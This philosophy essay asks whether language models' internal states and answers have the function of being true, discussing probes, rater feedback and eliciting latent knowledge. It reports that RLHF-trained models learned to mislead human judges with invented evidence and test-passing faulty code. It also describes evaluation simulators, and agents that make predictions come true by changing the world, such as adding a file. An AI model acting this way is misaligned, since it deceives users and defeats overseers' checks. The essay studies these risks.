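They are more cautious about the first stage of training. Many sentences have been written about Canberra, and most of them reflect a much smaller number of facts. A network that memorised the sentences would need far more parameters than one with states that corresponded to the facts behind them. So pressure to predict text efficiently may also be pressure to track what the text is about, at least in some limited domains.

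Their main evidence comes from Othello, a board game in which players capture an opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network, Othello-GPT, on written records of games. It was trained only to predict the next move and wasn't given the rules or a picture of the board. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found patterns in its activity that corresponded to whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed this activity so that a square went from "yours" to "mine", the network's predictions changed to suit the altered board. The network must therefore have been using these patterns to predict moves, rather than just producing them as a by-product.

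Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the pattern has the function of carrying information about the position on the board. They acknowledge that a game has fixed pieces and strict rules, while ordinary text is much messier. Another difference matters more for truth: in Othello, the moves so far completely determine the position, so correctly predicting what can come next never requires a false view of the board. A web page can say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a model that predicts the page correctly has to predict the false statement. Othello-GPT shows that prediction can produce states about something other than strings of symbols, but it can't show what happens when the text is wrong.

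Prediction might still favour a state that tracks which city is really the capital. Such a state would help the model predict sentences about embassies, the arrival of foreign ministers and the building where parliament meets, which have little in common except that they depend on where the government sits. Other states could track how careless a writer is, which would help the model predict when "Sydney" will appear. This would be like the division of labour inside Martínez's bark beetle. Nobody can tell from the model's predictions alone whether it divides the work this way, so one has to examine its internal states.

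### Maps that nobody uses

Researchers have often found structures inside trained models that resemble parts of the world, and Williams describes several. Abdou and colleagues (2021) gave three language models prompts containing colour words and compared the resulting activity with a standard scheme that arranges colours by how similar they look. Words for similar colours produced similar activity, to a modest but statistically significant degree. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) read the dates of events and the locations of places from the activity inside models. Events fell in chronological order along some directions of this activity.

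A structure like this resembles a map, but Williams thinks the resemblance is not enough to show that the model represents the thing mapped. Structural correspondences are easy to find. With enough freedom in matching one thing to another, the cracks in a ceiling will correspond to some railway network. Williams holds that a correspondence can give a state its content only if the system uses it and this use explains how the system succeeds at some task. Cells in a rat's brain meet this condition if their connections mirror the layout of a place and the rat uses that correspondence to find a short route.

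Williams raises a second, subtler possibility, that an internal structure matches the world only because it matches something else that does. For example, the words "violet" and "purple" appear in similar sentences, and the colours look alike. The model may be using only the similarity between the sentences, in which case its internal structure's resemblance to the colours does not explain its success.

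Williams admits that the condition about tasks also creates a difficulty. A rat uses its map to get somewhere, but a model that only receives and produces text doesn't seem to go anywhere or do anything with colours. Williams still takes seriously the possibility that models represent things in the world. Gurnee and Tegmark's map is a possible example. If a model used the map to work out which of two cities is further north, and its answers got worse when researchers distorted the map, we could explain the model's success partly by where the cities are.

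Similarities between models don't settle what their states represent either. Some researchers have found that large models, even of different kinds, increasingly agree on which inputs are similar, and have suggested that the models are converging on the structure of reality. But Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that to know what a state represents, we have to know what it does in the model and what counts as success or failure. They also report that when Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for chance matches, which become more common as networks grow, many of the similarities disappeared and only more local ones remained.

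### States about what people say and think

A state might help a model give accurate answers by tracking something other than the facts. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, accepts the two conditions for the sake of argument but denies that current models meet the selection condition. It argues that training on prediction gives models states that represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects these states towards what people believe, as expressed in their texts and their judgements of answers.

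On this reading, a model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia may contain no error. If one of its states represents that people generally think Sydney is the capital, and they do, then that state is true even though the answer is false. In that case, fine-tuning has not given the state the function of being right about Australia.

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant treats a language model like a scientist's model of the climate and concludes that it represents a class of appropriate text that its makers have constructed. This conclusion is about what the whole model represents to the people who use it, so it doesn't rule out states inside the model that represent something else.

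Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that fine-tuned models have only a borrowed connection to the world. A frog goes hungry if its detector keeps going off when there are no flies, but nothing happens to a model that calls Sydney the capital of Australia unless a rater objects. Flies were therefore part of the selection that produced the frog's detector, whereas the model's states were selected through raters, who had their own connection to the world. Cojocariu concludes that teleosemantics, which gets its credibility from animals without language, loses its explanatory power when applied to systems selected for using language well.

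But people borrow their connections too. A child learns from a teacher that Canberra is the capital, and if she says "Sydney", usually the only consequence is that the teacher corrects her. Shea counts this kind of feedback among the processes that can give states functions. Cojocariu could answer that the child has already encountered many things for herself before anyone teaches her about capitals. He thinks that organisms get in touch with the world through experience, and that language has to link up with this. That may be so, but this requirement about experience needs an argument that doesn't come from teleosemantics.

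*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) presents the worry about borrowing as a worry about control. The people who supply the texts and the feedback can change both as they like, so there is no guarantee that a model's states will keep tracking the facts. Teleosemantics does not require such a guarantee. The frog's state can represent food even if an experimenter throws it pellets. Raters pose a more specific problem. The reward depends on their judgments of the facts, and where those judgments are wrong, a state that tracks the facts may lead to less reward than one that tracks the judgments.

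### The ten questions that decide

Suppose raters judge a model's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions and reward the answers they believe are true. Their beliefs are true on 90 of the questions and false on the other 10. A state that tracks the raters' beliefs will earn the model 100 rewards, while a state that tracks the truth will earn it 90, so training will favour the first. If the raters look up the facts on those 10 questions before they judge, the state that tracks the truth will earn 100 rewards and the state that tracks their initial beliefs will earn 90.

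| What the state tracks | Rewards if raters rely on their beliefs | Rewards if raters check the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The raters' original beliefs | 100 | 90 |
| The truth | 90 | 100 |
| The raters' final verdicts | 100 | 100 |

The 90 easy questions don't affect the comparison between tracking the truth and tracking the raters' original beliefs. Another 900 like them would raise both scores by 900 and leave the gap at 10. If the raters check *k* of the 10 contested questions, the state that tracks their original beliefs scores 100 − *k* and the one that tracks the truth scores 90 + *k*, so truth does better only when *k* is more than 5. Whether a model has states for tracking the truth therefore depends on how its raters dealt with the contested 10%, not on their being right about the other 90%.

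The last row of the table suggests that checking may not be enough. When the raters check everything they were wrong about, their final verdicts are all true, so we can't tell from the rewards whether a state is for tracking the verdicts or for tracking the truth. The same problem arises in Stich's example of the rat, because the light always went with the food.

Suppose the raters now know all the answers but press the wrong button on 5 questions in every 100, at random. No state of the model can track their verdicts perfectly and earn all 100 rewards, because nothing in a question shows that a rater will press the wrong button. The best the model can do is track the truth, which will earn it about 95. Millikan relied on a similar point in her reply about infected flies.

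Raters' mistakes favour states about what raters think only if the model can predict those mistakes. It can predict many of them, because people tend to share misconceptions and write them down, and the model has already learned from what they wrote. But when nearly every text in the training data gets something wrong, the model may have no state that could track the truth about it. If the raters then check the facts, training may teach the model only to repeat the right answer to that one question.

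*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* therefore seems too sweeping if it means that fine-tuning always gives states the function of tracking human beliefs. That would be right for subjects on which raters make predictable mistakes and don't check. Where they do check, or where their mistakes are random, Coelho Mollo and Millière better explain why a state lasted. One model could easily contain states of both kinds.

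### What raters approve when they are in a hurry

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning makes answers more accurate or only more convincing. They trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing computer programs. They then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct, and compared the judgements with the right answers.

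The fine-tuned models convinced the judges more often but were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that the judges accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 points for the programs. Some models had learned to back up wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the tests people were likely to try.

This result fits the middle column of the table. The models moved towards answers that people approved of, but those answers were no more likely to be true. The models were small by current standards, and the judges would presumably have caught more mistakes with more time. The experiment also measured only what the models wrote, so it doesn't show what any particular internal state was tracking. A model might invent evidence for a wrong answer whether or not something in it tracks the right one.

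### When guessing pays

Even raters who know all the answers can give models a reason to say things that are probably false. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". This puts a model in the same position as Owens's quiz contestant. If it is 10% confident of an answer, it gains a tenth of a point on average by giving it and nothing by saying "I don't know".

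Kalai and colleagues suggest taking points away for wrong answers and telling the model how many. Choose a level of confidence *t* below which the model ought not to answer, and make the penalty *t*/(1 − *t*). If the model's confidence is *p*, it can expect an answer to earn

> *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, for instance, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 80% confident can expect to gain 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 70% confident can expect to lose 0.2.

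Both ways of scoring reward a state that tracks which answer is most likely to be true, since this makes for better guesses. Only scoring with a penalty for wrong answers also rewards a state that tracks how likely that answer is to be true. Under that scoring, a model that lacks this information will either lose points on bad guesses or miss points by not answering. Without the penalty, the information is useless for deciding whether to answer, because the model should always answer. So if developers kept the models that scored best without the penalty, some of those models' states might well have the function of picking out the truth, but the scoring would not favour models that declined to answer when they were likely to be wrong.

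### Functions from use

A company that runs a chatbot may not know how its raters handled contested questions, but it wants the chatbot to answer correctly now. Some philosophers think this present aim is a better basis for assigning functions to the model's internal states than the model's past.

One objection is that nobody designed the states inside the model. An engineer who builds a clock knows what each cog is for, but a language model's useful patterns emerge during training, and the engineers mostly don't know which patterns do what. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, Hurshman (2024) concludes in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* that the parts of such networks have no functions that derive from intentions, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the parts work.

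The abstract takes the opposite view. A system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it for some purpose. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has that function, even if its training only involved predicting text. The function of a part of the system is then whatever it does to help the system perform its own function, even if nobody knows about the part.

The example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. The Romans used it for that reason, without knowing that some of its minerals formed tiny plates that stopped it from cracking. According to the abstract, forming the plates was still the function of those minerals, because the plates helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted. A pattern in a language model could similarly get its function from what people want the chatbot to do.

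Deployment functions are a kind of design function and, unlike mere role functions, they allow for failure. If people rely on the chatbot for facts, a state that should carry information about Australia but doesn't is malfunctioning. According to the abstract, these functions also suit researchers who study the insides of models, because they usually want to predict and repair failures in the tasks people use models for now. Deployment functions would even apply to a network that got its parameters by chance, the counterpart of Swampman, as soon as somebody used it.

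The proposal works well for the concrete, but it doesn't automatically make truth the function of a model's states. The concrete's function was to withstand the sea, while the function of the minerals in it was to form plates. Suppose a chatbot answers factual questions by using a state that tracks what most people think, which is right on 90 questions out of 100. The chatbot's function is to give true answers, but the state contributes to this by tracking opinion, so that seems to be the state's function. When the state leads the chatbot to give the popular but false answer "Sydney", the chatbot has failed, but the state may have performed its function.

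Deployment functions also vary with the deployer. A company might use a model to answer customers' questions, and a propagandist might use an identical copy to write plausible falsehoods. The same state could help with both tasks, since knowing what is true makes it easier to avoid saying it. The state would have the function of carrying accurate information in both copies, but only the company would count a false statement to users as a failure. Someone who explained the state's function by its training wouldn't have to consider how either of them used the model.

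If functions come from deployment, then truth is somebody's intended aim. The company wants true answers, and this gives the model's states a function connected with truth, even though the company has never heard of those states. That puts them between the thermostat's strip and the state in Dretske's rat. But if nobody had wanted anything from the chatbot, its states would have had no deployment functions, so they can meet only the weak reading of "without an agent's intention".

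Fine-tuning often involves intentions too, since developers may tell raters to prefer accurate answers. But on the selected-effect theory, these instructions don't determine the states' function. If the raters follow them and check the facts, they favour states that track the truth. If they rely on what they already believe instead, the states will have the function of telling people what those people already think, even though the developers intended the model to tell the truth.

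## Telling truth-tracking states from truthful answers and truth-seeking systems

Suppose a company's raters do check the facts, and training gives some of its chatbot's internal states the function of tracking the truth. The chatbot's answers may still have some other function. Imagine that people use it to play the murderer in a detective game. It needs to keep track of where the knife is to avoid contradicting itself, but the function of its answers is to mislead the detectives. If one of its states is wrong about the knife, that is an error, whereas a false alibi is what the players want.

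Answers can also have the function of being true when the system that gives them doesn't seek the truth. A speaking clock announces the time to anyone who calls it. If it is ten minutes slow, it fails to do what people built it to do. But it never checks its time against another clock, and it would go on announcing the wrong time for years if nobody corrected it.

A system can also seek the truth even if the function of its answers is not to tell the truth. An undercover detective, for example, wants to know who runs the gang but lies to nearly everyone who questions her.

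People who ask whether a chatbot "cares about the truth" may therefore be asking whether some of its internal states have the function of being true, whether its answers have that function, or whether the chatbot as a whole has truth as its goal. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

### When an internal state is a belief

If the chatbot's record of the knife is a belief, Burge's argument implies that it has the function of being true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as criteria for finding beliefs inside a language model.

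Suppose researchers can read a number between 0 and 1 from a model's activity whenever it processes a sentence, and they want to know whether this number shows how strongly the model believes the sentence. The number should be accurate, which means it is usually high for true sentences and low for false ones, at least on subjects the model has learned about. The numbers should also be coherent, so if "Canberra is the capital of Australia" gets 0.9, its negation should get about 0.1. The model has to use the number, so that lowering it for the Canberra sentence would change where the model writes that the Australian parliament is. Finally, the measurement should be uniform, which means the same one works for geography, chemistry and football.

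Accuracy isn't enough, because the number might measure only whether a sentence sounds like something from an encyclopaedia, which would match the truth about capital cities but could easily differ from it on other subjects. Coherence isn't enough either. Numbers describing a fictional world in which Sydney was Australia's capital could be perfectly coherent, and Herrmann and Levinstein expect that many structures inside a model would come close to passing the coherence tests researchers currently use.

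Uniformity seems the least secure of the four. A person whose brain handled football and chemistry quite differently would still have beliefs about both. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this criterion departs from some popular definitions of belief, and that on many accounts belief doesn't require internal representations. They treat it as a matter of degree and expect real models to fall in the middle. The criterion is attractive mainly because a uniform state would let researchers find out what a model believed about a subject they hadn't tested.

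### The case for belief and the case against

Goldstein and Levinstein hold in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that belief requires both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They think there is strong evidence that models have internal representations. For example, every game of Othello starts with one of four moves. When researchers removed all games starting with one particular move from Othello-GPT's training data, it did just as well on those games as on the others, so it can't simply have memorised what it saw. Another network learned to add hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. At first it got every training example right but did badly on new ones. Later it developed a general method, equivalent to moving round a circle, and then discarded what it had memorised.

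They are much less sure about the second requirement. In one experiment, models played the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. An early version of ChatGPT made more generous offers as the proposer after playing the responder. The model may have been taking the other player's position into account, or talk of fairness earlier in the conversation may simply have made fair offers more likely. That model and its successor in the experiment are now old, so the result is a weak guide to current systems.

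Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious difficulty is that a small change in the wording of a question can greatly change what a model does. They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation may involve a different agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. This isn't absurd, since a person who forgot everything each night could still have beliefs during the day. The second is that the model may have stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say whatever serves that goal. But this could explain almost any pattern of answers, so to make it convincing, someone would have to find the stable beliefs that the answers depart from.

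Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give a much more sceptical argument. When somebody says "A bat is stuck in the window", she may be talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, depending on what she intends. They argue that words in general need intentions to give them meanings and that language models have no suitable intentions, so the same sentence produced by a model isn't about either kind of bat.

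Even if this is right, a model might still have beliefs. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, someone who reads French aloud without understanding it still has a mind. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye also deny that models have even implicit beliefs about what words mean. Implicit beliefs, in their sense, need not involve concepts or be expressible in language. One of their reasons is that the word "bat" enters a model as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about.

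That is true only when the word enters the model. At each later layer, the model revises the word's list using the words before it, so "bat" can have one list after "cricket" and another after "fruit". They also say that the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and so has no way of knowing that its numbers stand for language. This shows that the network's general design doesn't give it beliefs about language, but leaves open whether training on language can.

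Their best argument involves an imaginary community that writes exactly the sentences English speakers write but means very different things by them. A model trained on their texts would end up with the same parameters as one trained on ours, so neither model seems sensitive to what the words mean. A teleosemanticist can reply that physically identical states may represent different things because of their histories, as with Dretske's two cars. It is also hard to imagine how the texts could be identical. If "Canberra" named a soup, people would hardly have written so much about its parliament. The community's words would have to be about things that form the same pattern as the things our words are about, which would make it less surprising that the same network could represent either.

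The argument about outputs matters more for the claim that a chatbot's answers have the function of being true, since something meaningless can't be true or false. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that people can learn from what chatbots produce. They say readers give the words an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them. A reader might do the same with an ant's trail that happened to spell out a sentence. A company can still want its chatbot to produce words that are true as people will naturally read them. A chatbot that produced "The capital of Australia is Sydney" would then have failed, even if, strictly speaking, it hadn't said anything.

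### What probes have found

Researchers who look for beliefs inside models often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property, such as the truth of a sentence, from a model's internal activity. We can think of each list of numbers in that activity as a point in a space with many dimensions. In 2024, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that true and false statements separate roughly along one direction in this space, a result often called "the geometry of truth". Other researchers made models more truthful by pushing the models' activity along such a direction.

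*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) later complicated this by showing how a probe's output for one sentence depends on the sentences before it. We should expect a belief to depend on context to some extent. If a text says that all trains have stopped for the night, the model's state for "The last train has gone" ought to change. The probes did respond to such contexts, and moving a premise along the truth direction affected where the conclusion lay on it, so the direction seems to play some part in how models draw inferences. But the probes' outputs also often changed with contexts that had no bearing on whether the sentence was true, which is hard to explain if they were detecting a stable belief about the world.

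Context also makes honesty hard to test. Suppose a model says that the last train leaves at ten, but in another conversation, after reading a long story about a new timetable, says that it leaves at eleven. One of the answers could be a lie, but Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the story may have changed what the model believes, in which case it was honest both times. They think that in the worst case there may be no fact that settles which beliefs to attribute to a current model.

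Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied a clearer case. A model playing Charles Darwin will readily assert that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, as people of his time believed. The experiment was meant to show whether playing a role changes only what the model says or also what it represents as true. Sturgeon and colleagues did most of the work on Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download and examine, and repeated the main tests on the smaller Qwen 3 8B.

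They used 15 characters: ten historical figures and five typical people of some period. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. They trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements and scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also had the models assert the characters' false beliefs, then challenged the models with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked the models questions whose answers depended on those beliefs.

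Simply telling a model to play a character got it to adopt the character's identity every time, but had little effect on what it represented as true. Training on 300 examples of the character's answers also had little effect. A longer procedure called Open Character Training, which includes training the model to describe itself as the character, did more. For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues tested "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many other ways. These are the results for Llama:

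| Training | Rise in probe score for the falsehoods | Stood by them when challenged | Reasoned from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of the character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the last one concerns different falsehoods and its probe score is only for those about historical atrocities. The paper also gives the 0.12 elsewhere as the gap between the two kinds of falsehood at an earlier layer of the network. Still, the first row shows that a model can say something fluently and in character while its internal states hardly change. When challenged, the model often took the claim back while staying in character.

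In the first row, the falsehoods that the characters would have believed scored 0.43 on average after this training. The training had raised them by only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 before the model was playing anyone, well above the average of 0 for ordinary false statements. The probe may therefore partly measure how plausible a statement is or how often people have asserted it. The aether, for example, sounded plausible, and many people have written as if it existed. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track likelihood or coherence rather than belief, though they found that the direction separating the two kinds of falsehood was almost unrelated to the truth direction.

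The probe scores modestly predicted whether the models would maintain a statement when challenged. Models trained on the 300 answers maintained statements with a probe score one standard deviation below average about 7% of the time, and those one standard deviation above average about 27% of the time. This suggests that the probes were measuring something related to that behaviour.

### What a probe cannot show

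A researcher may be able to tell whether a sentence is true from a state whose function isn't to carry that information, just as a doctor can learn from the thumping of a heart.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines the relevant kind of information as the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

> I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. Suppose half the sentences in a test are true. Before looking at the model, we have 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a given sentence is true. If a probe is right 90% of the time on both true and false sentences, about 0.47 bits remain after we see its output, so the probe has given us about 0.53 bits of information. The calculation would be the same if the model never used the state the probe was reading.

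For this reason, carrying information is only one of the conditions that Yetman lists as jointly sufficient for a state to be a representation. The system must also be able to exploit the information, doing so must enable related behaviour that stays much the same when conditions change slightly, and the state must help cause that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the printer's, but someone who uses the map to find a street doesn't use that information.

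Researchers can test whether a model uses a state by changing the state and seeing whether the model's answers change to match. But even a state that the model uses may not have the function of carrying information about truth, since training may have favoured it for tracking what raters believe.

### Truthful answers and honest answers

To decide whether a player is offside, a football referee relies on a linesman who is right 99% of the time. This time the linesman is wrong, and the referee repeats the mistake. His call is honest, because it is what he believes, but it isn't truthful. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce its definitions of truthful and honest answers. An answer is truthful if and only if it is true, and honest if and only if it is the answer that the system's own beliefs make most probable.

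A second referee is also honest, but he wrongly thinks that his linesman has taken a bribe, ignores a correct report and gives the wrong decision. The first referee lacked the information he needed, whereas the second had it and drew the wrong conclusion. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, these are the only ways honesty and truthfulness can differ. If a system's observations determine the answer and the system is capable enough, its honest answers will be exactly the true ones.

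One might therefore try to train a system to be honest by rewarding true answers, though its trainers can only reward answers that they can check. If an infallible video review checked every call, a referee rewarded for correct calls would do best by always saying what he thought most likely. But a system that reads weather reports might be able to work out from the temperature and rainfall whether the sun was shining in a place where nobody measured the sunshine, and its trainers couldn't reward it for getting that right. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of training a system to report what it believes about such things, which is known as "eliciting latent knowledge".

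In another of Friedl and colleagues' examples, an engineer trains a model to classify computer programs as correct or incorrect. To add numbers to the example, suppose she judges 1,000 programs, all correctly, and rewards the model whenever it agrees with her. A model that classifies programs by whether they work would earn 1,000 rewards, and so would one that classifies them by whether the engineer would think they work. She then gives the model 100 harder programs, 40 of which have faults too subtle for her to see. If the first model can detect these faults, it will be right about all 100, but she will think it is wrong about 40. The second will be right about only 60, but she will agree with it every time.

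The second model is an "evaluation simulator". The paper's main theorem says that training like this may produce a simulator rather than an honest system, even though the feedback was perfect. It makes these assumptions:

- The reward follows the evaluator's best guess about the right answer.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere.
- The training procedure is indifferent between systems that do as well as possible in training, so it might produce any of them.

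The framework also assumes that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that each question is about the value of one of these variables, and that the system isn't mistaken about what it directly observes. A companion theorem covers evaluators who do make mistakes in training. If a system can learn to predict those mistakes, then every fully capable system, meaning one that earns the most reward in all circumstances, will be a simulator.

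The main theorem shows that simulators may arise, but it gives no reason to think they are more likely than honest systems, and real training procedures probably favor one over the other. A network might find it easier to work out whether a program is correct than to work out both that and what a particular engineer would miss. But a language model has already learned a good deal about people's mistakes from their writing. Friedl and colleagues suggest that researchers might base feedback on a model's internal activity as well as its answers. The theorem wouldn't cover such training, but a model might then learn to satisfy the probe that reads this activity, just as it might learn to satisfy the engineer.

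The theorem also doesn't show that a simulator's answers lack the function of being true. If the engineer uses the model to find faulty programs, that gives its answers a design function, which they fail to perform 40 times in 100 when the programs are hard. So a company that rewards true answers may end up with a system whose answers have the function of being true but which doesn't report what its own internal states indicate.

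### Changing the map and changing the world

The theorem about predictable mistakes and the one about when honesty and truthfulness coincide also assume that the system's answer doesn't affect anything in the world that helps determine its reward. A verdict on whether a computer program works meets this condition, but a prediction about a bank might not. If a trusted system announces that a bank is about to fail, people may withdraw their money and cause the failure.

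In *Teleosemantics!*, an essay explaining his conversion to that view, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski discusses why a map is about a territory and not the other way round. Information can't explain this because it is symmetrical: a map reduces our uncertainty about a town by the same amount as the town reduces our uncertainty about the map. Demski answers that the map is about the town because someone has adjusted the map to fit the town. He admits that people could also improve the fit by changing the town. A mapmaker who has drawn a bridge that isn't there could erase it from the map or build it in the town. Demski thinks the map is about the town mainly because the map is the part that gets selected.

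This causes trouble for an agent whose intended aim is that its beliefs be true. Suppose the salesman believes that he will sell exactly 100 cars this month, and on the last evening he has sold 99. He can change his mind or buy a car himself. If he only wants his belief to be true, either will work. Someone who wanted to know how many cars he could sell would see that buying one himself was no help. But the aim that Steglich-Petersen describes, "believe it if and only if it is true", doesn't distinguish between changing his mind and buying the car. If he buys the car, he treats his belief like Anscombe's shopping list, when he should treat it like an inventory.

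The selected-effect theory handles this better. The mechanisms behind the salesman's beliefs lasted because they changed his ancestors' beliefs to suit the facts. If he buys the car, his belief becomes true because he changed the facts, which isn't how those mechanisms came to be selected. So a belief can have the function of being true without giving anyone a reason to change the world to fit it. The risk arises when an agent represents the truth of its beliefs as a result to bring about, and it grows with the agent's power. Such an agent might, for example, poison everything in a garden to make it easier to predict what will happen there.

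An agent might also choose its statements for their effects. Demski considers the worry that an agent that judges everything by its consequences would never choose statements for their accuracy, so its statements would have no meaning on a teleosemantic view. He doesn't accept this, because such agents could still cooperate and make accurate statements a subgoal. That seems right, but we would still have to find out whether a particular agent had that subgoal.

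In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world without having goals of its own. This looks like a good way to avoid the salesman's temptation, because a system without the goal of having true beliefs has no reason to make them true by changing the facts. Truth would not be its intended aim, but its internal states and answers might still have the function of being true, as a speaking clock's announcements do. Whether we called truth the goal of the whole system would depend on whether it did anything to correct itself.

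One objection is that a lack of goals doesn't guarantee honesty. Friedl and colleagues list the Scientist AI among systems meant to be honest by design, and say that their results apply to it too. A system can simulate an evaluator without wanting anything from her. However, their main theorem requires training that rewards agreement with an evaluator and doesn't favor any one of several equally successful systems. The theorem might not apply to a system trained in another way, but we would still need some other reason to expect that system to be honest about things nobody could check.

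Another objection is that training can favour answers that change the world even if nothing in the system aims at this. Suppose that if the system predicts a bank will fail, customers will panic and the bank will fail with a probability of 0.9, but if it predicts the bank will survive, the bank will survive with a probability of 0.6. If developers keep whichever version makes the most correct predictions, they will favour the one that causes panics. They could avoid this by scoring only predictions that nobody had acted on, or by asking the system what would happen if nobody read its answer. But this protection would come from how people train and use the system, not from its having no goals.

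Users can also supply the goals the system lacks. Someone could ask it which of a hundred actions would make the most money, carry out that action, and ask again. The system would only be answering questions, but it would be part of a larger system whose goal was to make money rather than to reach the truth.

### What evidence each claim needs

Researchers who want to show that an internal state has the function of being true can reasonably start with a probe. They should then check that the state fits with others, works on new subjects and changes the model's answers when they alter it. After that, they need evidence about its function. If they could afford it, they might train two copies of a model identically except that one copy's raters looked up the facts on contested questions, while the other's relied on what they already believed. If a state came to track the truth on those questions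 only in the first copy, that would be good evidence that training had favoured it for tracking the truth. For a function that comes from use, they would need to show that the state helps with what people use the model for because it carries accurate information, not because it tracks popular opinion.

Whether a system's answers have the function of being true depends on what training has favoured or how people use them. A company's instructions to its users may be better evidence of how people use the answers than anything inside the model. A high score on a test of facts shows that the answers are often true, but not that truth is their function. To find out whether the system is honest, researchers have to compare its answers with its internal states. The most useful questions are those the system can probably answer correctly but its evaluators would probably get wrong, because an honest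 system and an evaluation simulator would answer them differently.

A test of whether the whole system has truth as its goal must let it look for evidence, not just answer questions. We can then judge it by the same signs as the woman at the station, such as whether it checks more carefully when a mistake matters. The test should also give it a chance to cheat. Suppose an agent has predicted that a folder will contain 50 files, and it finds 49. It can correct its prediction or add a file. If it adds a file, its goal was to make the prediction and the folder match. If it corrects the prediction, it may have wanted to know how many files there were, or it may only have learned to leave other people's folders alone. To tell which, researchers could let it add files where nobody would mind, and see whether it still counts the files.
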